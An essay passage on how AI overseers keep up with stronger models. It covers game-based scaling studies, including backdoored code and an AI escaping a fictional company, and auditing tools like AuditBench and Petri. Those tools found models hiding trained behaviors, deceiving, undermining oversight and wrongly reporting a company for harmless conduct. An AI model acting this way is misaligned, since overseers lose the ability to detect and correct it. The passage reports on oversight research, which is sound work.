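They rated the models with *Elo* scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is lower than its opponent's by some gap, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), which is 36 percent at a gap of 100 points and 9 percent at 400. Each model got one score for playing the overseer and another for playing the opponent. Engels and colleagues then examined how these scores rose with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

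| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious feature in a program | The opponent's | 10.0% |
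| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The overseer's | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

The third column matters for an overseer whose model stays a fixed distance behind the developer's. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched in some game, and both models then gain 200 points of general ability. If each of those points adds 1 point to the overseer's skill and half a point to its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 64 percent. If those rates are reversed, it falls to 36 percent. An overseer could therefore improve its chances without closing the gap in general ability, provided that it can choose audit methods in which its skill rises faster than the developer's as both models improve.

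The percentages in the table also assume that the overseer may work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. This helps only in games that favor the overseer. Suppose an overseer would beat an equally able opponent ten times in eleven. Against one that is 400 points stronger, it would win half the time in a single stage. With two stages of 200 points, it would win each 76 percent of the time and both 58 percent of the time. In a game that favors neither side, going from one stage to two would lower its chance from 9 to 6 percent. (Both examples assume that skill rises point for point with general ability.)

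These results are more a warning than a forecast. A gap of 400 points is large, and there is no reliable way to convert an overseer's lag in months into points. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and the games were much simpler than a real audit. The backdoor result is also less alarming than it sounds, because stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding the ones that did.

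*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes earlier work in which weak models could judge strong ones in some settings but failed when the gap between them became too large. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies negotiations between unequal models, cites experiments in which deception became more common as the gap grew. If these findings hold, an overseer that falls further behind may face more deception and find it harder to detect.

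### AI agents as auditors

Researchers have also begun to test AI agents on tasks closer to an audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models and had an AI investigator look for their hidden behaviors. Each model had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and didn't reveal it when asked directly.

The investigator's success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the target model. It did better on models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations. Training a model more thoroughly not to confess made the behavior harder to find. An overseer therefore can't assume that an investigator with a good record will do well on the next developer's model. The developer's training records might help the overseer more than a stronger investigator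 would, since the records could reveal what kind of hidden behavior to expect.

Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. One AI model acts out a scenario with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools it tries to use. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception. Anthropic's first published trial covered 111 scenarios and 14 models, and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. It also showed that people need to read the transcripts, because some models tried to report a company for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

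Tools like this let an understaffed overseer easily try many scenarios. But a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the scenarios may have missed the problem or the model may have recognized the test. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but its research up to late 2025 found no evidence that they did so unprompted.

### Can a company's own model audit it?

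Petri lets its user choose which models conduct and score an audit, so an overseer can audit one company with another company's model. This reduces the risk of shared blind spots and guards against a model favoring its own developer. Such favoritism could be unintentional, since a model trained on a company's own account of its safety methods might be more likely to accept that account.

METR criticized Anthropic despite depending on it as a supplier. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR's staff could check an analysis by hand or repeat it with another model. Both checks are harder when the AI has read millions of log entries and reported only a few.

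An overseer could plant errors to test whether a model favors its maker. Suppose it inserts 100 false statements into copies of Anthropic's records and 100 into copies of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's model finds 90 of the errors in OpenAI's records and 70 in Anthropic's, it might be favoring Anthropic, or the errors in Anthropic's records might be harder to find. If OpenAI's model finds 90 in both, favoritism becomes more likely. This test would be cheap, but it works only for errors the overseer knows how to invent.

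Honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation also call for different precautions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on drafts and other material that Anthropic had shared, and METR said its methods wouldn't be robust against a developer trying to game the review. A stronger AI auditor would have been working from the same material.

### Equal access, several suppliers and public computing

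The most direct remedy is to give the overseer the same model on the day the developer's employees get it. Recent proposals would go further and give it to everyone. Brinton would restrict developers to publicly released models for their internal research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successor. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) builds on that suggestion by proposing that the developer be required to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first.

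Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. Preparing a model for release slows research, and a more powerful model might provoke a government response. The developer may also expect to earn more by reaching the next breakthrough sooner. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* similarly warns that the most important systems may become invisible to policymakers.

But wide release has its own dangers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous to use for building its successor. That is a strong reply if the worry is that the model might misbehave, but a weaker one if the worry is misuse by criminals, because a developer has more control over who uses a model when only its employees have access.

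Even if a model isn't public, a law could require its developer to give an overseer the internal version, without the usual refusals, and enough computing power to use it properly. This would also avoid a problem with Patel's plan, which would allow public models to refuse advanced AI research. Under that plan, auditors checking a claim about such research would have the latest model but not the ability they needed. Enforcing equal access would require checking which models the company's employees used and when, which a modest model could do from complete logs.

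Equal access also means someone could steal the model from the overseer. If the overseer runs its own copy, its security has to be as good as the developer's. If it uses the model on the developer's servers instead, it needs protection against the developer reading its questions.

Using several suppliers costs less and requires no new law, and rival models are often close in ability. Epoch AI notes that skeptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. If three models each missed 20 percent of the flaws in a safety report, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss fewer than 1 percent. But if half of the flaws each model missed were also missed by the other two, the overseer would still miss at least 10 percent. Using several American suppliers also doesn't protect a foreign overseer if the US government asks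 all of them to withhold their models.

Public computing would be a more dependable fallback. An overseer with its own machines could run open-weight models on confidential records without a developer's permission. Governments can also train models themselves. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that used public supercomputers to train a national model and released its weights, data and code. Training a model that matches the frontier this way would cost far more than any safety institute's budget. But an overseer that mainly compares documents with logs may find a reliable six-month-old model more useful than a better one that a supplier could withdraw halfway through an audit.
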